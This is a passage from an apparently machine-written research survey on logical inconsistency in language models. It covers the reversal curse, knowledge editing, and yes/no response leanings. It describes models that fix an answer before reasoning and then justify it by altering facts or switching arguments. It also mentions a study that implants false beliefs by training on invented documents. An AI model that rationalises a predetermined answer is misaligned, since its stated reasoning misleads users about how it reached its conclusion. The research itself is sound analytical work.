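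Pooling answers probably accounts for much of the remaining difference. Chawla and colleagues combined the answers from both presentation orders and four wordings before fitting their mixture, while Wasson and colleagues tested each order separately. Pooling makes it easier for a mixture to fit, as the averaged moral choices showed.

An earlier experiment supports this explanation. Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025), in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, gave ten versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 choices between gambles, such as a 7 in 24 chance of winning $5.00 or an 8 in 24 chance of winning $4.75. The models made 60,000 choices across five sets of five gambles. The researchers tested whether the choices fit a single ranking and whether they fit a mixture of rankings. They report only 11 substantial violations in 600 tests, all in versions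 with post-training.

As in the moral study, the models had to answer with a single token, so answering without reasoning does not by itself make choices break the mixture condition. But Song and colleagues pooled the two presentation orders, and their statistical test allowed for chance deviations. A model that always picked the first gamble would have passed, because pooling would have made every probability 0.5. Gambles are also easier to rank than moral violations, since they differ only in the prize and the chance of winning it.

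Differences between the tasks are unlikely to explain the whole disagreement, because Chawla and colleagues' mixture did particularly well on the Moral Machine, which is also about morality. Differences between the models might matter more. The studies have no models in common, and several of Chawla and colleagues' models reasoned before answering, while those in the moral study could not. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites work by Tak and co-authors in which models that used more reasoning tokens were substantially better at obeying the axioms of rational choice, including transitivity. Applying both analyses to the same answers, with and without pooling, would separate these explanations.

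### A good fit is not an ordering inside the model

Chawla and colleagues describe a language model as a "parliament of thoughts". They suggest that pretraining on millions of authors and post-training on the preferences of many raters leave a model with several perspectives, whose combined weight determines each answer. In a footnote, however, they say only that models behave *as if* they chose from several orderings, and make no claim about the mechanism.

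Pairwise choices cannot establish that a model's answers come from a particular mixture of rankings, because different mixtures can produce the same probabilities. If half of a model's answers come from the ranking A, B, C and half from C, B, A, every comparison is 50–50. The same is true of an equal mixture of B, C, A and A, C, B. A model that ignores the items and always picks the first one has no ranking at all, but its comparisons are also 50–50 once the researcher pools both orders of presentation.

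Chawla and colleagues note that cycles can also arise if a model compares items on several dimensions, or if the noise in its judgements of different items is correlated. They acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish correlated noise from several orderings. Pooling the wordings also means that a model that used a different ranking for each wording would look like a mixture, even if it never varied within a wording.

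The same uncertainty affects research on people. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober argue in *Transitivity of Preferences* that there is no unambiguous evidence that individuals violate transitivity, although a well-known 1969 experiment seemed to show that they do. A person whose preferences are transitive on each occasion but change between occasions can make choices that look cyclic when researchers combine them.

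Better evidence that a language model contains these orderings would have to come from something other than the choices used to infer them. Chawla and colleagues propose looking for the orderings in the models' written reasoning or in their activations. If an activation pattern marked the answers in which DeepSeek-R1 treats Denver as a huge city, and changing that pattern moved Denver down the ranking, Denver's two positions would describe something inside the model as well as summarising its answers.

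Even then, the orderings would not have to come from sources that disagree, since models can contradict themselves even after training on facts that all agree. Disagreement is a natural explanation for several moral orderings because many authors hold different values. It is a less natural explanation for geography, since few authors believe that Denver is the third largest city in the country.

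## When the training facts all agree

Even if every text about Denver agreed on its population, a model could learn from those texts and still contradict itself about Denver. Pretraining does not compare a model's answers to different questions. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, write the quantity it maximises as a sum over tokens:

objective = average over texts of Σᵢ log P(tokenᵢ | the tokens before it in the same text).

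For the text "Rome is north of Madrid", the training objective rewards a higher probability of "Madrid" after "Rome is north of". The model answers "Is Madrid north of Rome?" correctly only if another text covers that question or if learning this text also improves that answer. Such *generalisation* is common, since models can answer many questions that no training text contains. But the objective does not guarantee it for any particular implied fact.

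The training objective doesn't prevent consistency either. Bachmann and Nagarajan point out that next-token prediction can represent any distribution over texts, including one whose answers never conflict. They also distinguish failures of training from errors that build up while a model writes. At an error rate of 1% per token, a 200-token reply contains at least one error with probability 1 − 0.99^200, or 87%. But a model can fail to give an implied fact even in a one-word answer, where errors have almost no room to build up.

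### The reversal curse

The best-known example is the *reversal curse*, in which a model that has learned "A is B" fails to produce A when asked a question that mentions only B.

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) showed this by training GPT-3 further on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Some facts always appeared with the name first, and others with the description first. Each set had 30 facts, each in 30 wordings. They then asked the model new questions in both orders.

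| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% correct | 0.0% correct |
| Description, then name | 96.7% correct | 0.1% correct |

Given a description, the model assigned the correct name no more probability than a random one. Larger models did no better, and neither did models also trained on other facts stated in both orders. A model can easily reverse "A is B" when the statement appears in its prompt, so the failure lies in what the model stores during training.

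Berglund and colleagues sketch an explanation. Training on "A is B" adjusts the model to predict B from A. The adjustment depends only on how well the model predicted B from A, not on whether it will later need to predict A from B.

Berglund and colleagues also tested real facts. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, for instance identifying Tom Cruise's mother as Mary Lee Pfeiffer. When given the parent's name, it named the celebrity child only 33% of the time, even with ten attempts at each question. The researchers asked this reverse question only about parents GPT-4 had already identified, so for those families the contrast is 100% against 33%. They suspect that most texts mention the celebrity first, but they could not check GPT-4's training text.

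Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* that a larger collection of text does not remove the problem. Most facts appear rarely, so even the whole internet will contain many of them in only one order.

### When a failed reversal is a contradiction

A model that cannot name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son lacks a piece of knowledge, but it hasn't yet contradicted anything. Suppose it has already said that she is Tom Cruise's mother:

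| Next question | Answer | Contradiction? |
|---|---|---|
| Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son? | "I don't know" | No |
| Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son? | Another man's name | Not necessarily, since a woman can have two sons |
| Is Tom Cruise Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son? | "No" | Yes |
| Is she his mother or his aunt? | "His aunt" | Yes |

A wrong answer can contradict some of the invented facts. If a film has only one director, for example, naming someone else implies that Daphne Barrington did not direct it. Accuracy scores count wrong names and refusals alike as errors, so a score of 0% does not show how many answers were contradictions.

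Questions that mention both people can also be easier. *Distilling Directional Verification* (2026) reports that models that have trouble naming a child from its parent can still recognise the relation from child to parent. Given a parent and several candidate children, a program can therefore score each candidate from child to parent. Pairwise comparisons also mention both items, so they may be less prone to the reversal curse than open questions.

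Models still make mistakes when they have to choose an answer. In *Analysis of Inverse Relation Directionality in Large Language Models*, Efeoglu and Paschke (2026) gave five open models 5,457 multiple-choice items about relations such as "mother" and "child", which change when the two people are swapped. The models were systematically better in some directions than in others. Describing the relations did not reliably help, and replacing the names with invented ones could change the results.

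### Word order or the meaning of "son"

A model that fails to reverse "A is the father of B" may not have learned how "father" relates to "son". Or it may have learned this and still be unable to get from B to A. To tell these apart, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, trained small models from scratch on invented families. The training families came with statements in both directions, "A is the father of B" and "B is the son of A". For 500 test families, the text gave only the first. Four questions then separate the two difficulties:

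| Question after "A is the father of B" | Needs the link between "father" and "son" | Starts from B |
|---|---|---|
| A is the father of whom? | No | No |
| Who is the son of A? | Yes | No |
| Who is the father of B? | No | Yes |
| B is the son of whom? | Yes | Yes |

With suitable training, the models answered more than 95% of questions like "Who is the son of A?" correctly. They did far worse on questions that started from B, even when the question used the same word as the training text. The same gap appeared for symmetric relations such as "friend", which have no opposite word to learn. The gap almost disappeared for people's jobs, which the text stated in both orders. Word order therefore explains most of the failure in these models.

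Learning the rule took many examples, however. Zhu and colleagues put new names in the prompt and had the models complete sentences such as "A is the father of B. B is the son of". Accuracy was near zero with 2,000 training families and reached 95% with 10,000 when the training text described each family in ten different wordings. With only one wording, it was 13.5%. The rule that a father's father is a grandfather took even more examples. Accuracy was near zero with 50,000 families and 47.6% with 100,000. They did not test transitivity.

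Too many families caused a different failure. With 200,000 families, the models could apply the father–son rule to new names in a prompt, but they answered fewer than 5% of the questions about the test families they had read about. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the models' limited capacity to remember names. If so, these failures come from missing knowledge, since the models had the rule but had not retained the facts.

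### Reversal without reversed facts

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, found that adding sentences with no information in them, such as "The name of Bob is Bob", to the training text can help a model produce the reversed facts. They prove that this is enough in a simplified one-layer model.

Suppose Alice's husband is Bob. In a small table that leaves out the relation words, each cell gives the strength of the association from one name to another.

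| | To Alice | To Bob |
|---|---|---|
| From Alice | 1 | 1 |
| From Bob | *x* | 1 |

The fact about the husband requires the 1 from Alice to Bob, and the two identity statements require the 1s from each name to itself. The text doesn't determine *x*, the reversed fact. But in this kind of model, training tends towards the table with the smallest *nuclear norm*, a measure of complexity that is low when the rows resemble each other. The norm is √5, or about 2.24, if *x* is 0, and 2 if *x* is 1, so training fills in the reversed fact. Without the identity statements, only the cell from Alice to Bob has to be 1. The norm is then 1 if the other cells stay at 0, and filling in *x* would raise it to 2, so the reversed fact stays missing.

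Real models need more explicit examples. Ma and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 on 100 invented couples. It did not learn to reverse the relationships from sentences like "The name of Alice is Alice", but sentences like "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" raised its accuracy on questions like "Who is Bob's wife?" from near zero to about 50%. Accuracy was close to 100% when single-token numbers replaced the names, and 10% when the names were three tokens long.

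Many of the wrong answers came from a shortcut. The model had seen sentences that end by repeating a name, so it would say that the wife of Bob is Bob. It gave this answer about 60% of the time with the simpler identity statements. The extra training had replaced a missing fact with an answer that conflicted with what the model had learned about Alice.

### Models that fill in blanks

Another approach is to change how a model learns. *Masked diffusion models*, which generate text by filling in hidden words in any order, are much less prone to the reversal curse. The usual explanation is that training hides words at random, so the model is trained to predict A from B as well as B from A.

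Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, argue that this leaves out a step. Hiding A in "A is B" teaches the model to find A when B stands to its right. The reversed question puts B on the left. For a one-layer model, they show that B contributes to the score of answer A by

contribution = α × *Y*(A, B).

*Y*(A, B) is the strength of the stored association from B to A, and it doesn't depend on where the words appear. The attention weight α, which varies with position, sets how much the blank draws on B. Training with B on the right strengthens *Y*(A, B), and the model can reuse that association to answer a question with B on the left.

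One-layer diffusion models trained on only one order answered 34% to 56% of the reversed questions correctly, whereas comparable left-to-right models scored 0%. The score depended heavily on how the model represented position. It was 11.5% in one setting when position was mixed into the stored association, and 99.8% with a representation that does not alter the association and hardly disturbs the attention. In LLaDA, a large diffusion model, training on parent–child facts in one order also raised the probability of the right answer to the reversed question, though it stayed below that of the answer in the trained order. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) likewise cites recent evidence that diffusion language models still have reversal failures.

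Jeon and colleagues do not determine when this reuse goes too far. In comparisons, too much reuse could itself cause contradictions. If a model learns "Rome is north of Madrid" and reuses the association to complete "Madrid is north of", it will answer "Rome". A model has to learn both that the two cities are associated and that swapping them reverses the relation.

### One fact or two entries

A model may pass a reversal test because it stores one fact that it can use in either direction, or because it stores each direction separately. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, investigated which was true of two kinds of model. One kind fills in hidden words. The other predicts from left to right, but sees a copy of each text with words hidden before it predicts the full text. In training, most facts appeared in both directions, but the test facts appeared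 in only one.

| Test | Fills in hidden words | Left to right, after a copy with hidden words | Either, if training never hides A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial symbols | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Nonsense comparisons | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

(The nonsense comparisons are sentences such as "femp are more dangerous than glon".)

The last column shows that the models had to practise producing A and did not work it out from having learned B. Coda-Forno and colleagues then compared the models' activations for each fact and its reverse, and found them far apart. They also checked whether the same change in activations led from each fact to its reverse, as it would if the models had a general operation for reversing facts. A simple classifier could not reliably tell these changes from changes that led to other facts. They conclude that the models probably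 store a fact and its reverse as two separate entries, though a more complicated link could have escaped their test.

This fits the analysis of diffusion models better than it first appears to. The shared storage that Jeon and colleagues describe is the entry *Y*(A, B), which recovers A from B in either word order. Recovering B from A uses a separate entry, *Y*(B, A). Two entries can agree after training, but later training can change one without changing the other.

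### Variables that never appear together

Reversal involves a single fact, but many implied facts come from combining several facts. *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?* (2026) observes that the training changes so far each address one kind of failure, such as reversal or combination, rather than the general problem.

Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023) argue in *Why think step by step?* that models fail to combine facts because of the *locality* of their training texts, each of which tends to cover only a few closely related things. An encyclopedia's page on France names the capital and its page on Paris describes the climate, but perhaps neither refers to "the climate of France's capital". A model can combine what it learned from both pages if it first writes that the capital is Paris.

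They tested this in an artificial world of 100 yes-or-no variables, some of which influenced others. Small models learned from a million samples, each showing only a cluster of closely connected variables. For each world, the researchers chose 25 strongly related pairs and made sure that no sample contained both members of a pair. They then had the model estimate the probability of one variable given the other by three routes:

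- directly
- after generating values for intermediate variables that the researchers chose
- after generating values for intermediate variables that the model chose

The direct estimates were nearly perfect for pairs that had appeared together in training. For pairs that had not, both indirect routes were clearly more accurate.

A numerical example shows how the routes come to disagree. Suppose that A influences C only through B. If A is true, B is true with probability 0.9. C is true with probability 0.9 if B is true and 0.1 if it is false. Then

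P(C given A) = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

A model can learn all three of those probabilities from samples that show A with B or B with C. But no sample shows A with C, so the model's direct estimate of C from A may stay at C's *base rate*, the probability of C when nothing else is known. If the base rate is 0.5, the model would then give 0.5 when estimating C directly from A and 0.82 when going through B.

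Prystawski and colleagues prove a version of this for a chain of variables in which the training data include only neighbouring variables together and a small penalty discourages confident estimates. For variables further apart, the direct estimate of a yes-or-no variable is exactly 0.5. The estimate through the intermediate variables is λ × (true probability) + (1 − λ) × 0.5, with λ between 0 and 1, so it is always closer to the truth on average. If λ is 0.9, the estimate in the example is 0.79.

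The control experiments support locality as the cause. When samples showed nearly all the variables, the indirect route had no real advantage. When the clusters contained variables that were barely related, the models had no reliable steps to combine, and their direct estimates were close to the base rates. Generating irrelevant variables did not help either. Estimates from the indirect route varied between attempts, so the researchers averaged ten. With only one or two attempts, the indirect route was less accurate than the direct estimate.

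The same thing could happen with two cities. Suppose that no text mentions both Perugia, in Italy, and Trenton, in New Jersey. Texts about Italy put Perugia north of Rome, texts about the American east coast put Trenton south of New York, and quiz books point out that Rome is north of New York. Perugia must therefore be north of Trenton. (Their latitudes are about 43.1 and 40.2 degrees.) But a model that has to compare them directly may fall back on the common idea that Italy lies further south than New Jersey. Its four answers then form a cycle:

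Perugia > Rome > New York > Trenton > Perugia,

where ">" means "north of". If the direct answer is a coin flip and the other three are right, a cycle appears half the time, although every training text was true.

This extrapolates from the experiment to a case it did not test, and real models may have better information to use. Gurnee and Tegmark found approximate coordinates inside Llama 2, and a model that uses such coordinates can compare places that no text mentions together. Locality should matter most for pairs of obscure places whose latitudes are close or surprising.

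### Changing one fact

*Knowledge editing* adjusts a trained model's parameters to replace a single fact. It provides another test because it shows what happens to implied facts. One well-known set of edits changes the Louvre's location from Paris to Rome. If the edited model's answers put the Louvre in Rome and Rome in Italy, they should also put the Louvre in Italy.

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) tested such consequences for 4,000 edits in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*. For example, if an edit gives the musician Prince a new brother, that man's brother should now be Prince. The new brother should also become a sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records, because Prince founded it. The researchers counted only edits that had worked and related questions that the model could answer before the edit.

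The editing methods averaged between 38% and 66% across six criteria, some of which checked that unrelated facts stayed the same. Facts that followed logically from the edit were often harder to get right. GPT-2, edited with a method called MEMIT, got 58.4% of these right after false edits about randomly chosen subjects, 21.8% after edits with recent true facts, and 6.7% after false edits about popular subjects. Popular subjects have more related facts to update.

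Putting the new fact in the prompt, without changing the model, worked better. On LLaMA 7B, it beat the editing method ROME by an average of 29 points. The reversal curse showed the same contrast, since models could reverse a fact given in the prompt but not one they had learned in training.

Cohen and colleagues also sorted 200 failures for each combination of model and method, which helps to separate missing knowledge from contradiction.

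| Model and method | Old answer | No answer | Wrong or unrelated answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, ROME | 27% | 31% | 42% |
| GPT-2, fact in the prompt | 32% | 27% | 41% |
| LLaMA, ROME | 20.5% | 45% | 34.5% |
| LLaMA, fact in the prompt | 11% | 71% | 18% |

An old answer usually contradicts the edit, as when a model says the Louvre is in Rome but still places it in France, whereas a reply such as "unknown" does not. The last column includes both contradictions and irrelevant text. So in LLaMA, at least 45% of the failures after edits with ROME were cases of missing knowledge, and only about a fifth may have been clear contradictions.

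Later methods make the edit itself more robust but do little to update the facts that follow from it. *SUIT* (2025) compares three methods on 100 edits about popular subjects. Its own method and AlphaEdit always gave the new answer when the question used a different name for the subject. But its own method got only 25.7% of the logically implied facts right, AlphaEdit 21.0% and MEMIT 18.8%. All three scored zero on questions that reach the edited subject through another one, as with Prince and his record company.

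Even the better scores may overstate how far an edit spreads. *PropMEND* (2025), which trains an editing system to carry changes over to related facts, warns that a model can answer some test questions by copying from the edited fact. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* notes that an edit can change the answer to a question about A without changing the answer to the reversed question about B, as one would expect if the model stores the two directions separately.

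Editing is a harder test than ordinary learning because the model has already learned the old fact and its consequences from many texts. Spelling out more of the consequences in the new material helps. *ChainEdit* (2025) uses logical rules to find which other facts must change with the edited one. *Believe It or Not* (2025) implants false facts by training models on invented documents. Models took up the facts much better when the documents were consistent with the same imagined world and stated its facts directly. Making the documents look realistic mattered much less.

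## How wording and step-by-step reasoning change the answer

Conflicting sources and unlearned implications affect a model during training, but another cause of contradiction acts only when someone asks it a question. The model may lean towards "yes", "no" or the first option, whatever the question is about, and so give the same answer to two opposite questions.

### Why a leaning matters most when the model is unsure

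Suppose a model's information about two places gives a 70% probability that X is south of Y, which is odds of 7 to 3. Suppose also that the model has a bias towards "no" that divides the odds of a "yes" by four on every question. The odds of a "yes" to "Is X south of Y?" fall from 7/3 to 7/12, a probability of about 37%. The odds of a "yes" to "Is Y south of X?" fall from 3/7 to 3/28, or about 10%, so "no" is the more likely answer to each question.

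| Probability that X is south of Y, from the model's information | Yes to "Is X south of Y?" | Yes to "Is Y south of X?" | Same answer to both | Same answer to both, without the leaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 20% | 68% | 50% |
| 70% | 37% | 10% | 61% | 42% |
| 90% | 69% | 3% | 32% | 18% |
| 99% | 96% | 0.3% | 4% | 2% |

(The last two columns assume that the model samples the two answers separately.)

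With this leaning, the most likely answer to both questions is "no" whenever the probability in the first column is between 20% and 80%. In that range, if each question is asked many times, the majority answers will almost certainly contradict each other. A leaning could therefore explain contradictions between majority answers, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash's about the Ajay River and the Salar de Arizaro, which a mixture of consistent sources cannot explain.

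Song, Yu and Yoon (2025), in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models*, found that GPT-4o and three small open models leaned towards answering "no". They sorted questions by whether the model knew the answer, had it wrong or did not know, then asked each one both as a yes-or-no question and as a choice between two statements. The leaning was stronger in the yes-or-no form, so it seems to be towards the word "no" rather than towards denying things. It was strongest when the model did not know the answer.

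A model can also be unsure because it reasons badly. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) tested 29 models on some simple inferences, with all the necessary information in the prompt, yet most of the models had a fixed bias towards answering "yes" or "no".

Frequent "no" answers may instead reflect a real judgement, which asking the opposite question can reveal. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) describes models that were asked whether an action was wise and, separately, whether it was unwise or a mistake. Five models, including three from Google's Gemma family, were consistently cautious, answering yes to "wise" on 19% to 36% of questions and yes to the opposite wordings on 75% to 90%. Four others, three of them Qwen models, mostly answered no to both. They answered yes to "wise" on 15% to 20% of questions and usually to only 9% to 26% of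 the opposite ones.

A model's leaning towards "yes" or "no" can depend on the form of the question. *Same Judgment, Different Yes* (2026) reports that every model it covers leaned towards "no" on plain questions, in every language. On negative questions, such as "Isn't it…?", the leaning varied and was sometimes towards "yes".

### Counting contradictory pairs

Arcuschin and colleagues tested whether such leanings affect answers to factual questions. Their 4,834 pairs covered 29 properties, including places' latitudes, films' release dates, books' lengths and people's ages at death. They chose items that are not widely known and whose values differed by 5% to 25% of the property's range. Leanings should affect answers most on questions like these.

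Fifteen leading models of the time, plus one with only pretraining, answered each question ten times. The prompt told them to think step by step before giving a yes or no. Another language model then recorded the answer that each reply supported. A pair counted only if it met three conditions:

- The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points. This means that at least 15 of the 20 replies gave the same answer.
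- Across all questions with the same property and comparison, such as "south of" for natural features, the model's answers leaned towards yes or no by at least five points. (The correct answers were half yes and half no.)
- The question with the lower accuracy was the one whose correct answer went against this leaning.

The Ajay River and the Salar de Arizaro are one such pair. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered one of the two questions correctly 99% of the time and the other 37% of the time. Overall, 81% of its answers were "no", and the correct answer to the question it usually got wrong was "yes". This is consistent with a leaning towards "no".

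| Model | Pairs that met all three conditions |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, pretraining only | 3.25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.17% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.09% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.84% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 1.23% |
| GPT-4o | 0.37% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.37% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, up to 64,000 tokens of thinking | 0.25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
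| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, up to 1,024 tokens of thinking | 0.04% |

These figures count only strong, one-sided contradictions that fit a leaning, so they are much lower than the rate at which a user who asked each question once would meet a contradiction. For example, a model with no leaning that is right 80% of the time on every question would give the same answer to both questions in 32% of pairs (2 × 0.8 × 0.2) if asked each once, but only about 1% of pairs would meet even the first condition. A pair with seven yeses to each question would not count either, although the majority answers contradict each other.

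Stricter cut-offs lowered the rates but didn't change the ranking of the models. GPT-4o-mini's rate was 17.0% when a pair needed a difference of 40 points to count and 10.2% when it needed 60. Arcuschin and colleagues also collected 100 replies per question for the pairs counted in the eight models with the lowest rates. On average, 76% of those pairs still met the conditions, so roughly a quarter may have been counted by chance.

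### Altered facts and switched arguments

Each reply usually looks reasonable on its own. When Gemini 1.5 Pro was asked whether Robert Jordan's *The Great Hunt* is longer than Mark Z. Danielewski's *House of Leaves*, it said Jordan's book had more than 800 pages in seven of ten replies. When asked whether *House of Leaves* is longer, it said Jordan's book had about 600 pages in all ten. It said *House of Leaves* had around 700 pages for both questions, so it could answer yes to both.

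In other pairs, the model changes its argument instead of its facts. Gemini 2.5 Flash did this with the river and the salt flat, and Gemini 1.5 Pro did it with two Californian postcodes, 94531 and 95148. Gemini 1.5 Pro sometimes argued that American postcodes increase from west to east, which put 94531 further west. When the question was reversed, it sometimes argued that they increase from east to west, which put 95148 further west.

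A language model sorted the pairs that met the conditions. Among the eight models with at least 30 such pairs, a median of 52% of pairs had altered facts but no switched argument. A median of 45% had a switched argument, including 18% with unaltered facts. Arcuschin and colleagues warn that the boundaries between these patterns are imprecise.

Some replies reason correctly but end with the wrong word. For one pair of places in Syria, Gemini 1.5 Pro worked out that Deir Huwayt is south of Qabu Shamsiyah, but still gave the wrong final answer in most replies to the reversed question. The automatic sorting found this error in 94% of the counted pairs for Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking, so most of that model's contradictions may have arisen in the last word of the reply.

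### Was the answer fixed before the reasoning?

Arcuschin and colleagues think the models' answers are partly fixed before the reasoning starts, and that the reasoning then justifies them. They acknowledge that the wording of a question might instead change which facts the model recalls, and that those facts then determine the answer.

The altered facts fit either explanation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking, for example, could not reliably date the Tamil film *Puratchikkaaran*. Asked directly five times, it gave release dates from 1987 to 2013. Yet it answered yes all 25 times when asked whether the 1999 film *Taal* came out later, and 23 times out of 25 when asked whether *Puratchikkaaran* did. Dates recalled at random could not produce such one-sided answers. The model may have settled on "yes" and generated a date to match, or the words "*Puratchikkaaran* released later" may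 have made a late date more likely.

Wording can change what a model recalls. GPT-4o always placed the Chinese figure Zhao E in the Han dynasty when the question named her first, but called her a twelfth-century poet in six of ten replies when it named an Italian cardinal first. Only three of those ten replies reached the wrong answer, so the changed facts often did not support any fixed conclusion.

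The evidence for a fixed answer is better when a model changes its argument but not its facts, or reasons correctly and then gives the wrong answer, because different recall cannot explain either case. Arcuschin and colleagues also point to leanings across whole groups of questions, but these separate the two explanations less well. If "longer than" makes the model more likely to recall a high page count for the book named first, it will lean towards "yes" on every question of that form. It is harder to explain a leaning towards "no" by different recall.

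The researchers also examined Llama 3.3 70B's activations before it began to reason. They fitted a probe to predict the average share of yes answers for each group of questions. On properties left out of the fitting, the best probe accounted for 67% of the variation in these averages, so the activations contain information about the model's leaning towards yes or no before any reasoning. But the probe did not predict answers to single questions, and related properties, such as the latitudes of cities and of counties, could appear in both the fitting and test data. The researchers did not test whether changing the activations would change the answers.

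*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) adds such a test on other tasks. A probe could predict the model's final answer from its activations before it reasoned, and pushing the activations toward the other answer changed the model's conclusion. Some of the resulting reasoning contained invented premises or reached conclusions that did not follow. This is causal evidence that a model's state before it reasons can determine its conclusion. The paper interprets the direction as representing concepts relevant to the task rather than a dedicated signal for the answer, so recall may play a part.

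Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, compared the direct answers of three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with their answers after step-by-step reasoning. Their results suggest that reasoning changes the answer more often when the model's initial probabilities for the options are more even. When a model had initially given one option a high probability, its answer tended to stay right or stay wrong.

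Arcuschin and colleagues ran several controls, which rule out simpler causes:

- **Sampling.** GPT-4o-mini's rate was 13.1%, 13.7% and 12.7% at temperatures of 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0.
- **Longitude.** A model might refuse to call one place south of another if they are on opposite sides of the world. On 2,650 new pairs of places, those compared by latitude had nearly the same longitude, and the reverse. GPT-4o-mini still had a rate of 9.06% and Claude 3.5 Haiku 4.72%, but GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro had none.
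- **Forced answers.** Allowing "N/A" lowered Claude 3.5 Haiku's rate from 7.42% to 4.76%, but GPT-4o-mini's only from 13.49% to 12.81%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rose slightly.
- **Ambiguity.** One of the researchers checked 300 pairs that had passed the screening and judged 2% of them ambiguous.

That last figure is much lower than GPT-4o-mini's 13.49% but higher than the best models' rates. Some of the few pairs counted as inconsistent for those models may therefore be ambiguous questions. In one pair, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the larger thinking budget usually answered that Mérida, in Venezuela, was smaller than Pavlohrad, in Ukraine, and also that Pavlohrad was smaller than Mérida. Spanish Wikipedia lists Mérida's area as 27 square kilometres, while English Wikipedia lists it as 59.

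None of these controls distinguishes a model that fixed its answer before reasoning from one that recalled different facts each time. The evidence suggests that a leaning present before the reasoning has some influence, but it doesn't show that the model was justifying a fixed answer in every counted pair.

### Yes and no in moral dilemmas

The same tendency to answer no can determine moral advice. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of a person who is on an important call when their roommate has a serious problem. The model answers no both when asked whether the person should leave the call to help and when asked whether they should stay on the call instead of helping.

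In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared language models with samples of 285 to 491 people on realistic dilemmas, including some adapted from Reddit. According to 404 Media, people's answers to the Reddit cases differed by an average of 4.6 percentage points between opposite wordings. The gap for the four models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 points.

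The models also preferred inaction more strongly than people did. This preference is logically consistent, since someone can believe that causing harm is worse than allowing it. A "no" to "Do you leave the call?" could come from a preference for inaction or from a tendency to answer "no". Asking "Do you stay?" separates the two, because only a preference for inaction favours "yes".

Cheung and colleagues traced both tendencies to post-training. Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* that the chatbot version of Llama 3.1 had them and the pretrained version did not. Arcuschin and colleagues seem to have found the opposite, since their pretrained Llama had a higher rate than the related chatbot. But they prompted the pretrained model with five examples of the chatbot's reasoning, which may have passed on the chatbot's leaning. The two studies also used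 very different questions, so leanings may have more than one origin.

Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, tested ten newer models on 20 dilemmas with 1.35 million questions. A leaning towards "no" is easy to confuse with a leaning towards the last option, because "yes or no" puts "no" last. To separate the two, Huang asked both whether the model approved of a course of action and whether it opposed it, and offered the answers in both orders. With "yes or no", Claude Sonnet 4.5 without thinking favoured a course of action 91 percentage points less often when this took a "yes" than when it took a "no". With "no or yes", the gap was 49 points. The average of the two, 70 points, is the leaning towards the word "no". The leaning towards the last option added 21 points when "no" came last and removed 21 when it came first. The Google models leaned towards the first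 option rather than the last.

Someone who neither approves nor opposes can consistently answer no to both questions. This is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning was nearly indifferent on 17 of the 18 dilemmas in the main analysis and had almost no leaning.

Huang's model of these answers has the same form as the example of X and Y. It measures the model's own view θ separately, from ratings of how acceptable each course is, and then fits

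P(favours the course) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ ± *m*)/*s*)),

with a plus sign if favouring the course takes a "yes" and a minus sign if it takes a "no". The leaning is *m*, and a small *s* means that even a slight view leads to a firm answer. Dividing the odds of a yes by four corresponds to *m*/*s* = −1.4. For Gemini 3 Flash, the fitted value was −1.2, yet its answers showed little overall gap. Only three dilemmas were close calls for it, and a smaller leaning towards the first option worked in the other direction. A model can therefore pass a test of opposite questions because the questions are easy for it, and still have a strong leaning.

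Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that just replacing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)" changed models' answers, and swapping the order of two acts reversed many of the moral rankings described earlier.

### Does reasoning first remove contradictions?

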